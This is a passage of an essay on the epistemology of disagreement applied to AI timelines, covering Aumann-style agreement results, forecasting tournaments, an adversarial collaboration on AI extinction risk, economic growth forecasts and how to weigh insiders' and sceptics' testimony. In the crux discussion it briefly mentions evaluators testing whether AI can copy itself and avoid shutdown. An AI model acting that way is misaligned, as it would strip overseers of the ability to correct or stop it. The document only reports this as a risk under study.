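A conversation like this doesn't have to take long. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that two people with a common prior can very probably get within ε of each other by exchanging a number of bits that grows only as 1/ε². For a gap of ten percentage points, that is on the order of a hundred bits, however much each person knows. Working out what each message implies is harder. Aaronson found a way for reasoners with limited computing power to imitate ideal ones, but the time it takes grows exponentially in 1/ε⁶, and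 for the same ten points 1/ε⁶ is a million. So people who disagree can't blame a lack of time to talk, though they might reasonably say they can't work out everything the other person's opinion implies.

In *Disagreement Is Unpredictable* (2002), the economist Robin Hanson proves that people who meet Aumann's conditions can't openly predict the direction in which they will next disagree. If you expected a friend's next estimate to be lower than yours, you would already have a reason to lower yours. Ana can be almost certain that her friends' figure will still be below hers next month, and Ben can be almost certain that his colleagues' figure will still be above his, so at least one of Aumann's assumptions must be false of them.

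### The charge of self-favouring

In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), Tyler Cowen and Hanson argue that most people who disagree fail to meet their own standards. They attribute typical disagreements partly to random influences on belief and partly to each person's prior belief that they reason better than others. People usually object to this sort of self-favouring when they criticise someone else. Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, in the sense that people exempt themselves from a rule they apply to everyone else and may be deceiving themselves about it, not that they lie about what they believe.

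The charge applies to both sides of the argument about AI. Ana may think her friends have never looked at the subject properly, while they think she has spent too long with people who talk about nothing else.

One reply, which permissivists would be sympathetic to, is that rationality doesn't require a common prior. Probability theory covers how people should revise their credences but not where they should start. Stephen Morris made this case at length in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995).

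In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), Hanson proves that people who agree closely enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. Suppose separate coin tosses before birth inclined one twin to expect rapid technological change and her brother to expect slow change. The tosses had nothing to do with AI. To keep her prior after learning about them, she would have to believe that her coin was more likely to land as it did in worlds where AI progresses quickly, and that her brother's coin was unrelated to AI progress.

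Hanson's argument excludes keeping a prior merely because it is one's own. It still allows priors to differ, because people can also disagree about where their priors came from. Ana's friend at the hospital may say that working there taught them something real about how institutions change, but the friend is then appealing to evidence, not to a prior.

Another reply is that the other person may not be updating. In the four-state example, B moved only because A would have changed the answer in state 3. Suppose B thinks A has probability s of being stubborn and repeating 1/2 whatever happens. B's credence after hearing the repetition should then be 1/(2+s). This is 1/2 if B is sure that A updates, 0.4 if B thinks there is an even chance that A is stubborn, and 1/3, where B started, if B is sure that A is stubborn.

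Distrust can therefore keep two good reasoners from agreeing. It is a reasonable defence of continued disagreement if there is evidence for the distrust, such as a friend giving the same forecast whatever happens. But if Ana's only evidence is that her friends still disagree with her after she has explained herself, they have the same reason to distrust her.

### Four months of persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested how far people move in practice. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of disasters and other long-run outcomes. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear war, biology or existential risk in general.

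The tournament had four stages. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, as well as for accuracy on questions that would soon have answers. They also gave participants a financial incentive to write persuasive explanations. To do well, participants therefore had to understand why the other side believed what it did.

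Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert ended up giving a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Neither group had persuaded the other much.

The gap between superforecasters and AI experts widened on whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. According to Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the median superforecaster's probability fell from 5% to 2.5% during the tournament, while the median AI expert's stayed at 25%. This raised the experts' median from five times the superforecasters' to ten times.

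The groups were often much closer on short-run questions. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. Both dates turned out to be too late. But agreeing more about the next few years didn't lead the groups to similar views about extinction.

The tournament was a weak test of persuasion in some respects. Participants had dozens of questions to discuss, and some reported that their teams became less active as the months passed. One complained that they had met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that a couple of months of discussion, spread over so many topics, was enough for people new to the arguments about AI.

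### Eight weeks on one question

Rosenberg's team designed the follow-up to address these complaints. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what they disagree about and what evidence would change their minds. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation doesn't recover for at least a million years.

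The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to give more than 10%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on a shared forecasting platform, and every two weeks one sceptic and one concerned participant held a video call and tried to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also had a reading list and could question specialists from organisations such as the AI company DeepMind.

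By the end, the median concerned participant had gone from 25% to 20% and the median sceptic from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned camp moved, but by only about 8% in log odds. The concerned camp's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times at the end.

The discussion achieved even less than this suggests. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of the AI model GPT-4. Only one of the six mentioned learning more about a substantive point, which was how often other species have gone extinct since humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, a sixth did so only to correct a typing error, and four lowered theirs. The sceptics' average fell from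 0.54% to 0.46%.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the two camps still disagreed. In a survey at the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on each side, and each camp described the other's case largely as the other camp did. Most participants were satisfied with their opponents, though three in the concerned camp were not. A person can summarise an argument without understanding why anyone finds it compelling, but these participants had far more opportunity to understand that than most people who argue about AI.

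The choice of participants makes the result harder to interpret. The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly. The sceptics had already taken part in the tournament without accepting the case for concern, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. Such people are probably harder to persuade than people in the middle. However, some people who give extreme forecasts on one occasion will give milder ones on the next, regardless of the arguments they hear. With 11 people on each side, the study can't separate these effects. It is good evidence that two committed camps can understand each other and still disagree, but weak evidence about someone like Ana's friend, who gives 5% without having thought about it much.

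The sceptics' low starting point also limited how far they could expect to move. If you give something a 0.1% chance, you can't consistently think you're more than 10% likely to raise your estimate above 1% later, because the average of your possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must equal your present one. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability involve less extreme probabilities than this question about extinction, and evidence about them arrives sooner.

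### What would change their minds

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers produced about 250 ideas and tested 33 of them. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the pair of opponents that Rosenberg's team used as typical, learning the answer should on average reduce the disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

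The median participants in the two camps were almost equally confident that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The camps gave similar chances of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. They disagreed mainly about how quickly more capable AI would change the world.

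McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better cruxes in *Conditional Trees* by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and named events that would change it, along with further events that would matter if the first happened. The answers form a branching diagram of questions called a conditional tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how it would change their own probability of extinction.

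One can use those answers to calculate a question's value of information, which is how much someone should expect to learn from its answer. This value is low when the answer is predictable, including when the question is about a shocking but extremely unlikely event.

One way to do the calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If p is the current credence in extinction, its entropy H(p) is -p log₂ p - (1-p) log₂(1-p), which is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Let c be the probability that the answer to a crux is yes, and let p₁ and p₀ be the credences in extinction if the answer is yes or no, respectively. Learning the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty by H(p) - c H(p₁) - (1-c) H(p₀). Dividing this by H(p), the fall if you learned for certain whether extinction will happen, gives a percentage of the maximum.

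Rosenberg and colleagues give an example in which a concerned person starts at 25% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of coming true. Their forecast will fall to 6.2% if it does and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. Learning the answer would reduce the entropy of the forecast from about 0.81 to 0.77 on average, removing about 5% of the person's uncertainty. In another example, a sceptic starts at 1% and also gives a crux a 20% chance. Their forecast will rise to 3.37% if the crux comes true and fall to 0.41% if it doesn't, which removes about 9% of their uncertainty on average. At least half of the people in each camp had a question about as informative as these.

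In McCaslin and colleagues' comparison, near-term questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. But even the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response, scored only 6.3% of the maximum for superforecasters. A popular question about when machines will match human intelligence scored 0.14%. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also put a lot of weight on whether AI had been successfully aligned, so an event could change one side's mind but not the other's.

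Only eight superforecasters rated most of the questions, and they had to forecast unlikely events many decades away, so these figures are rough. Future researchers may find better questions. Both studies also measured one question at a time, and several surprises together could have a much larger effect than any one of them.

In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute found that one test result would nearly close a gap between experts' and superforecasters' forecasts. They asked eight experts, chosen for experience in machine learning or in forecasting AI, and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow at least as much in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. Effective compute counts both additional computing power and better algorithms. The median expert gave a 20%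 chance and the median superforecaster 8%. If tests showed AI outperforming human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%.

Almost all of the change in forecasts came from the superforecasters, which suggests that the experts already expected something like this result. Tests on tasks lasting a day made little difference to either group, since many participants expected AI to pass them by 2027 anyway. Asked to suppose that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, most experts thought a threefold speed-up more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which is still well short of the pilot's threshold.

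The two groups came close to agreeing about the speed of research but disagreed about its effects on society. The researchers asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 and a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. Superforecasters gave each a median below 0.5%, and experts gave each more than 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed that AI progress sped up threefold or even tenfold, but the gap remained. Some of it may arise because experts generally took a threefold speed-up to imply artificial general intelligence, while superforecasters were divided on this. The sample was tiny, and METR calls the results only suggestive, but they fit the adversarial collaboration well.

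### Economists and technologists

The same problem appears in the dispute over AI and economic growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade, which range from 0.1% to 30%. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the disagreement comes mainly from economists' belief in weak links, the steps in production that AI can't speed up and that hold back all the others. A company with instant research may still have to wait for a factory or a permit.

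The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that economists and AI insiders disagree about AI's effect on growth mostly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. He thought economists would expect similar effects on growth if they expected AI to become as capable as insiders do.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked people to forecast the economy, first without assuming any level of AI progress and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Respondents between October 2025 and February 2026 included 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, and 38 superforecasters. The median economist expected the US economy to grow 2.5% a year up to 2030, and 3.3% a year if AI progress was rapid.

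The researchers then broke down the variation in the economists' forecasts by source. They imagined picking a scenario, then an economist, then an outcome from the range that economist considered possible in that scenario. Each economist's own uncertainty accounted for about 84% of the variance in growth up to 2030. Disagreement about growth in a given scenario accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about the likelihood of rapid AI progress accounted for only 0.3%.

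The economists still disagree about AI. A quarter of them gave slow progress a probability below 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Those differences hardly affect their growth forecasts because most of them expect rapid AI progress to raise growth only modestly. Suppose two economists both expect 2% growth without rapid progress and 3.3% with it. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 40%, their overall forecasts are only 0.4 percentage points apart. If both expected 15% growth with rapid progress, their forecasts would be 3.9 points apart.

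So Cunningham may still be partly right about the most bullish insiders. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include people with the most extreme expectations, and that respondents could have imagined different abilities under the label "rapid". They don't think the second problem had much effect, because most people who departed from the scenario did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. But the study shows that persuading economists to expect faster AI progress wouldn't be enough to bring their growth forecasts near 15% or 30%. The economists mostly cited past growth rates, slow adoption, demographics and institutions as their reasons.

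Economists raise another objection that doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes, so an engineer could predict every future benchmark correctly and still not answer it. Anthropic's recent scenarios for annual growth range from 2.4% to 15.4%. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), a reply to those scenarios, the economist Diane Coyle points out that almost all such studies are about how far AI could raise productivity, and few are about what people would want the additional output for.

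An article in Asterisk Magazine, by a sceptic who has debated explosive growth for years, attributes the debate's lack of progress to weak arguments. A recent model by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti is an example. Under some assumptions it produces growth that exceeds 20% a year and rises without limit, and under others growth stays much as it is now. Readers could therefore come away from the model with whatever view of weak links they already held. When the evidence is weak, people should stay close to their initial views, which the article traces to a lifetime of evidence that has little to do with AI.

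This explains well why arguments fail to persuade, but it doesn't fully answer Aumann. Even when the arguments are weak, each side still learns what the other believes. If the technologist's expectations really do sum up a lifetime of evidence, then they are evidence the economist can use, even if the technologist can't put that evidence into words, just as B in the four-state example didn't need to know what A had seen. The technologist can use the economist's expectations in the same way.

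### Which assumption is failing

Not knowing each other's credences is the least likely reason that people still disagree. Participants in the adversarial collaboration could see each other's forecasts and had eight weeks to question them. Real people can't reach strict common knowledge, but by Aaronson's measure the participants had ample opportunity to get close to agreement.

People don't update as perfect Bayesians. But ordinary mistakes should push forecasts in both directions, so they can't easily explain why one camp's forecasts stayed far above the other's throughout. Biased updating could explain it, for example if people examine unwelcome arguments more harshly than welcome ones. Rosenberg and colleagues leave this possibility open, and none of these experiments rules it out.

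The evidence most clearly suggests that the two sides lacked a common prior. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned camp started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. They also differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which affects how people interpret almost all evidence about advanced AI. Experience shaped these starting points, so they aren't priors in Aumann's strict sense, but they worked much like different priors because participants couldn't share that experience in a few weeks.

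Part of the difference seems to be about whom to believe. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for each camp was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk over the coming years. The researchers think the most likely reason is that people expect peers they trust to change their minds only if important new information has appeared. So the participants treated other people's opinions as evidence, much as Aumann's theorem requires, but they gave a great deal of weight to people who already agreed with them and very little to the capable opponents they were debating. This looks a lot like the self-favouring that Cowen and Hanson describe, except that people favour their whole camp rather than just themselves.

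Ana and Ben can each test their starting point by asking Hanson's question about where it came from. If Ana expects rapid change because she has watched AI systems take over parts of her work, she has evidence that her friends lack and can show it to them. If she expects it because of books she happened to read at nineteen, her expectation deserves no more weight than her friends' habit of expecting things to stay as they are.

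## Deciding who is a peer, who knows more and who has an interest

After eight weeks of argument, the sceptics and the concerned participants understood each other's case but still gave most weight to people who already agreed with them. Whether that was reasonable depends on how they had decided whom to trust. If Ana counts people as peers only when their timelines resemble hers, she will never find a peer who disagrees with her, so she will never correct her forecast because of a peer's disagreement.

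So Ana needs to judge her friends on grounds that don't include their answers, as Christensen's Independence rule requires. Elga's idea of judging people "before" thinking the question through needn't mean earlier in time, so Ana can do this even though she may have formed her timeline years before she met some of these friends. People can often set aside part of what they know. In Elga's example, someone who has met Jennifer Lopez and read about her in the tabloids can still say what they think of her apart from the tabloid stories. Ana can ask how accurate she would expect each friend to be, given their work, past predictions and time spent on the subject, if she didn't know what any of them had concluded about AI.

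Elga also points out that a person can be your peer on arithmetic and not on euthanasia. This matters for AI because a timeline combines several questions. Suppose Ana and her friend at the hospital each estimate the chance that AI will be capable enough to transform society, and then the chance that, if so, society will change that much by the end of 2031. Ana's 60% comes from 80% times 75%, and her friend's 5% from 50% times 10%. If they agree that Ana knows more about capability and her friend knows more about how institutions change, both will arrive at 80% times 10%, which is 8%. Averaging their overall forecasts in log odds would have given 22%. But if the friend's 5% came from 10% for capability and 50% for social change, the same deference would take them both to 40%. They need to know which half they mostly disagree about before they can tell who should move and how far.

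### When people disagree about everything nearby

This way of judging peers fails for Ann and Beth, two friends in Elga's example who disagree about abortion and most questions connected with it. Ann can't judge Beth's reliability on abortion without relying on views that Beth disputes. Beth's good sense about mathematics or films doesn't help, because Ann's view of which abilities carry over to ethics is also part of what they disagree about. Elga even accepts that if Ann thinks Beth has been wrong often enough, Beth's disagreement should make Ann more confident.

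Disputes about AI timelines also come bundled with other disputes. People who expect transformative AI soon tend to think that benchmark scores measure useful skill, that AI systems really reason, and that automated research could make the economy grow much faster. Many sceptics reject all three claims. Ana could then say that her friends have been wrong about several related questions, and so are not her peers.

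She would probably be counting one disagreement several times. Suppose she and a friend disagree on five such questions, and she is 70% confident of each of her answers. If the answers were unrelated, the friend would have about a 0.2% chance of being right on all five. But if they all follow from one assumption, such as that an AI which passes a test can do the corresponding job, the friend has a 30% chance of being right on all five. Five disagreements with a single cause therefore give her little more evidence about the friend's judgement than one would.

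The AI bundle also differs from Ann and Beth's because some of its questions get answered. In 2025 someone might have said that AI would never do first-rate original mathematics. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, found with an unreleased version of the company's AI model Claude. Ana may fairly count this against a friend who had ruled it out, because she can see that the friend was wrong without relying on her own forecast for 2031. Her friends may equally count it against her if she once predicted that her employer would have no accountants by now. Such results won't settle whether AI systems have minds, but Ana and her friends can mostly leave that question out, since a forecast of what AI will do doesn't depend on whether it is conscious.

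Elga applies the same reasoning to a person's former self. If Ana expected transformative AI around 2060 until last year and has changed little else in her outlook, her former self was nearly a peer, and her old forecast deserves a fair amount of weight unless she can name the evidence that changed her mind. If she has changed her mind about almost everything related to AI, Elga would let her discount the old view. This is a little worrying, because the more of her opinions she has changed, the less her old ones can serve as a check on the new ones.

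### What a layperson can check

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how someone who can't judge a technical question directly could decide which of two rival experts to believe. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, assessments of each expert's competence (including formal qualifications), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

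Goldman's definition of an expert is hard to apply to AI forecasting. An expert in the full sense must have a substantial body of true beliefs about the field and the skill to use it on new questions. Being somewhat less wrong than everyone else isn't enough. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of it. There are experts in the full sense on training AI systems and on the history of economic growth, but probably nobody can show that they are more than an expert in the weaker sense on the date of transformative AI.

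Laypeople usually can't check the technical premises of an expert's argument. They can still notice if one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman thinks they may take this as a sign of greater expertise. He warns that quick, smooth answers are a much poorer sign, because a practised debater can give them without knowing more. This matters here because people who expect AI to transform the world within five years have a strong reason to talk about it constantly, so they have probably had more practice than sceptics, who mostly spend their time on other things. Asking each side about the other's subject is more revealing. An engineer should be able to explain how AI will get past building permits and clinical trials, and an economist should be able to explain what would happen to growth if AI did most research.

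The agreement of other experts helps only if they reached their opinions at least partly independently. Goldman treats qualifications as a form of agreement too, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning is therefore good evidence that someone understands how AI systems work. But candidates for that doctorate, or for one in economics, are not examined on when AI will transform society. Superforecasters have a better qualification because they earned their title through measured accuracy, although mostly on questions with short horizons.

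Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the research sponsored by nonprofit organisations but only 5% of the research sponsored by drug companies. Some of this gap may exist because companies paid for studies of their more promising drugs. Even so, a favourable company study is weaker evidence for a drug than a favourable independent one, and an unfavourable company study is strong evidence against it. Goldman thinks biases shared by a whole field are more serious than financial interests, since an outsider who asks for a second opinion will get the same bias again. For example, researchers may habitually overstate their evidence because they all depend on the same funders.

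A past record may be the best evidence of the five. A layperson can sometimes check an expert's past answers because, as Goldman observes, a question can be hard at one time and easy at another. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Similarly, nobody needs training to check in 2026 what forecasters wrote in 2022 about the AI of 2026. Correct answers count for more when there were many ways to be wrong, so a forecaster who named the right year for a particular ability has shown more than one who said that AI would be important. But only short-range forecasts can be checked so far, and a person could be very good at predicting AI's test scores and poor at predicting its effect on the economy.

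*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) questions whether this approach reliably gives laypeople better-justified judgements when experts conflict. For AI, this doubt seems partly right. The five kinds of evidence often favour different people, and Goldman's account doesn't determine how to weigh a good record on short questions against a financial interest. But Ana only needs a rough idea of how much more often one sort of person would be right than another, and this evidence can provide that.

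### Should your own view count for more than one?

Suppose Ana has done all this and found several people who are at least her equals. In 2017 the doctor and researcher Gregory Lewis argued that, in nearly all cases, your credence should depend almost entirely on the opinions of your peers and of people better placed than you, and that your own conviction should weigh no more than one other peer's. He called this epistemic modesty.

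Lewis starts with the argument for giving peers equal weight. Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak, his peer Beatrice is 40% confident, and Lewis thinks both should move to 60%. If Adam protests that he has looked carefully at the leaves, he is counting the leaves twice, because he already used them to reach 80%. When the other person clearly knows more, Lewis thinks you should give your own estimate almost no weight.

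Ana can be modest in this sense and still speak up. Lewis recommends reporting your independent impression in public, so that others can combine it with theirs, but using your all-things-considered belief to make decisions. Someone can spend a career on an unpopular theory while accepting that it is probably wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI and decision theory, made the opposite case the same year in *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), the first chapter of the book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argues that how far you should trust a group depends on what happens when it makes a mistake. Nobody should expect to outguess the price of a large company's shares over the next few months, because thousands of capable people are trying to, and anyone who finds an error can make a fortune by trading on it, which corrects the price. People had no such incentive to correct the Bank of Japan. Yudkowsky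 had come to believe, from reading economists' blogs, that the bank was creating far too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars. Its governors got no bonus if the economy grew, and an outsider who spotted the mistake could neither fix it nor profit from it, so a committee of distinguished economists could go on being wrong for years.

In 2013 the bank, under a new governor, began creating money on a huge scale. Yudkowsky reports that the economy then grew by 2.3% after a period of decline, and treats this as confirmation. Barnett, in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, disputes that the new policy was so clearly beneficial. Yudkowsky also concedes that Nobel laureates had criticised the old policy, so an outsider who agreed with them was siding with some experts against others. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on how the example turned out. As Aaronson's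 *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* puts it, an outsider can plausibly be right when even insiders who agree would find it hard to act on what they know.

Bad incentives make it possible that a majority is wrong, but they don't show that it is. Yudkowsky warns in a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, that a careless reader will attribute every opinion they dislike to a broken institution. The incentives for forecasting AI timelines are also very different from those in the stock market. Nobody is rewarded for a correct forecast about 2031, or penalized for a wrong one, until 2031, when most people will have forgotten who made it. This applies to both the AI company's staff and Ana's friends, so a majority in either group could be wrong for years without much to correct it.

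Yudkowsky also objects that modesty gives you no way to decide whom to defer to. Most people believe in God, so an advocate of modesty who doesn't must have decided that most people are the wrong group to follow. But if that advocate may use their own judgement to choose a group, a religious believer may do the same and defer to priests. Lewis admits that people need some judgement of their own to get started. His credence in God's existence is about 10%, which he reaches by discounting believers who took their belief from one another and giving weight to groups he considers well informed. That procedure is reasonable, but it involves so many choices that two modest people could easily reach very different credences.

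Readers of Lewis's essay asked him whether you may stop counting people as peers because they disagree with you, if you have examined their arguments and found them bad. Lewis replied with the case of a crank who believes there are no more real numbers than whole numbers, contrary to a famous proof. The crank has also examined the arguments, and concludes that mathematicians are fools because they disagree with him. People who demote others for disagreeing will, as a group, do much worse than people who take disagreement as a reason to doubt their own arguments. Lewis would have you ask how you are any better before you dismiss experts as biased. Economists may have political biases, but amateurs have them too and know less economics.

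Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to design rules of reasoning around what a crank might do with them. He says people who have practised a method that measurably reduces errors should take that into account, and not describe themselves only as people who think their own reasoning is good, which is also true of cranks. This seems right, provided the improvement has been measured. Ana may rely on a record of accurate forecasts, but not on having read a lot about bias, because many well-read people on both sides have made bad forecasts.

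Many AI researchers dismissed the risks of advanced AI, and one reader thought their arguments so weak that it would be wrong to move far toward their view. Lewis said that one would have to weigh how much the researchers' expertise covered the question, which is difficult. But he saw no harm in moving toward them even if their reasons were unconvincing, since following experts usually works better than following non-experts. Another reader cited a survey of AI researchers and argued that their probabilities were not very different from those of people worried about AI. This reader thought the researchers were just more inclined to ignore any outcome with less than about a 10% chance. If so, there was little factual disagreement to resolve by being modest.

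Lewis has the stronger argument about demotion, and Yudkowsky has the stronger argument that choosing a group takes judgement. For someone in Ana's position, the two views differ less in practice than they seem to. If she accepts modesty, she can't keep her 60% estimate just because she finds it convincing, but she doesn't have to adopt the 5% estimate of the people she happens to know. She chose her friends for reasons other than their forecasting, and Ben's employer chose his colleagues.

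### What insiders can see

Lewis considers a hard case for any rule about deference. In the early 1940s, most explosives specialists would have denied that a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones was coming. The physicists of the Manhattan Project knew otherwise but could not say so. An outsider could still have looked for people who had talked to both groups and noticed whose view they moved toward, or asked what governments with access to both had decided to pay for.

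Frontier AI companies have comparable secrets. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that recent breakthroughs had shocked the companies' researchers, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. According to Mills, the models have not yet far surpassed people in virtually every field. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said the company may hold back even when doing so is costly.

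Insiders also use AI more heavily than other people do. Parekh (2026) reports in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* that a model produced about 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in 36 hours during a research run at Anthropic. He estimates that the most generous consumer subscription allows about 3 million in the same time, and he puts the gap with a typical subscriber at about fifty to one. He sees this as one reason insiders' experience differs so much from what ordinary businesses will see over the next two or three years. Heavier use therefore makes insiders better judges of what AI can do, but it may also make them worse at predicting how soon AI will change most workplaces.

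The fears that Mills describes are about safety and bear only indirectly on dates. They could even move two timelines in opposite directions. Someone forecasting when AI will reach a certain level of ability should choose an earlier date on learning that stronger models already exist. But if the forecast is about when AI will transform society, a later date might make sense, because a model that is never released can't change society much, and Mills reports that some employees want to stop training new models altogether.

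Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, thought the same report confirmed a worry he has had for years. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that what matters is whether people can control the models, and that "powerful" is a rather vague word. He also objects that chief executives with enormous financial conflicts of interest are deciding what to release. All of these views are compatible with long timelines.

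### How much an insider's forecast should move you

Insiders have reasons to predict rapid progress whether or not it is coming. Many presumably own shares that will be worth more if investors expect it. Working on the most important technology in history also carries more status than working on a useful kind of software. And people who expect transformative AI soon are more likely to apply for these jobs, so the staff would lean toward short timelines even if they learned nothing on the job.

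Insiders' testimony is still evidence, and its strength depends on how much more likely they would be to predict short timelines if short timelines were right than if they were wrong. Suppose you give short timelines a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and you think insiders would predict them with probability 0.9 if they are right and 0.6 if they are wrong. The ratio is 1.5, so hearing that prediction raises your odds to 1.5 to 4 and your credence to about 27%. If you think insiders would predict short timelines with probability only 0.1 when they are wrong, the ratio is 9, and the same testimony raises your credence to about 69%.

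A figure like 0.6 could arise if half of the insiders were convinced before they joined and predict short timelines whatever they see, while the other half respond to the evidence. Say the responsive half predict short timelines with probability 0.8 if short timelines are correct and 0.2 if they are not. Across the whole staff, the probabilities are then 0.9 and 0.6. A prediction of short timelines from someone in the responsive half would have a likelihood ratio of 4 and would raise your probability from 20% to 50%. So it is worth asking insiders what they expected when they joined and what has changed their minds since. An engineer who took the job for the salary, expected little and now expects a great deal is a much better witness than one who has predicted the same date since university.

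An insider who goes against the expected line is also informative, like the unfavourable drug-company study. With the figures of 0.9 and 0.6, an insider who does not predict short timelines should lower your credence from 20% to about 6%, a far bigger change in the odds than the usual prediction produces. The employees in Mills's report were arguing for something that could cost their companies a lot of revenue, which makes it less likely that they were just promoting the product. But voicing fear isn't entirely against their interest, since calling a model too dangerous to sell also makes it sound impressive, and Parekh suggests that airing such worries may be a way to slow the whole industry down. A reporter looking for worried employees will also tend to find them. Anthropic alone has well over a thousand staff, so two dozen sources are weak evidence of what most insiders think.

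Evidence that insiders make public is easier to use than their forecasts. Lewis advises anyone who thinks they know something decisive to publish it and see whether experts change their minds, and until then to guess how far experts would move if they saw it. METR's report on the speed of progress at Anthropic was a test of this kind. An outside evaluator looked at what insiders knew, and forecasters who read the report moved their dates earlier, though by different amounts. The public forecasts then partly include the insiders' knowledge, so someone who moves toward them and then moves again because insiders expect short timelines is counting some of the same evidence twice.

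### What sceptics have at stake

The same calculation works for sceptics. Suppose someone at 60%, like Ana, hears a sceptic predict long timelines. If sceptics make that prediction with probability 0.9 when it is right and 0.6 when it is wrong, the listener should fall to 50%. If they make it with probability 0.1 when it is wrong, the listener should fall to about 14%.

Few sceptics own shares that would rise if AI disappointed, but they have other interests. A critic who has predicted for years that the current approach will fail has a reputation to protect and subscribers who want to hear the same prediction again. An economist who forecasts 20% growth will look foolish to colleagues if growth is 2%, but one who forecasts 2% will be wrong along with everybody else if growth takes off. People whose skills AI might replace have a reason to hope that it won't. Self-selection can also make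 a group more sceptical. If some of Ana's old colleagues came to expect transformative AI and left to work on it, the ones who remain are disproportionately those who were not convinced.

The useful questions to ask about a sceptic are therefore much the same as those to ask about an insider. Has the person's forecast changed since 2022, and in response to what? Would they have given a different answer if progress had been twice as fast? A sceptic who still doesn't expect transformative AI by 2031, but who moved from 2080 to 2045 as the evidence came in, deserves more weight than one who has never moved.

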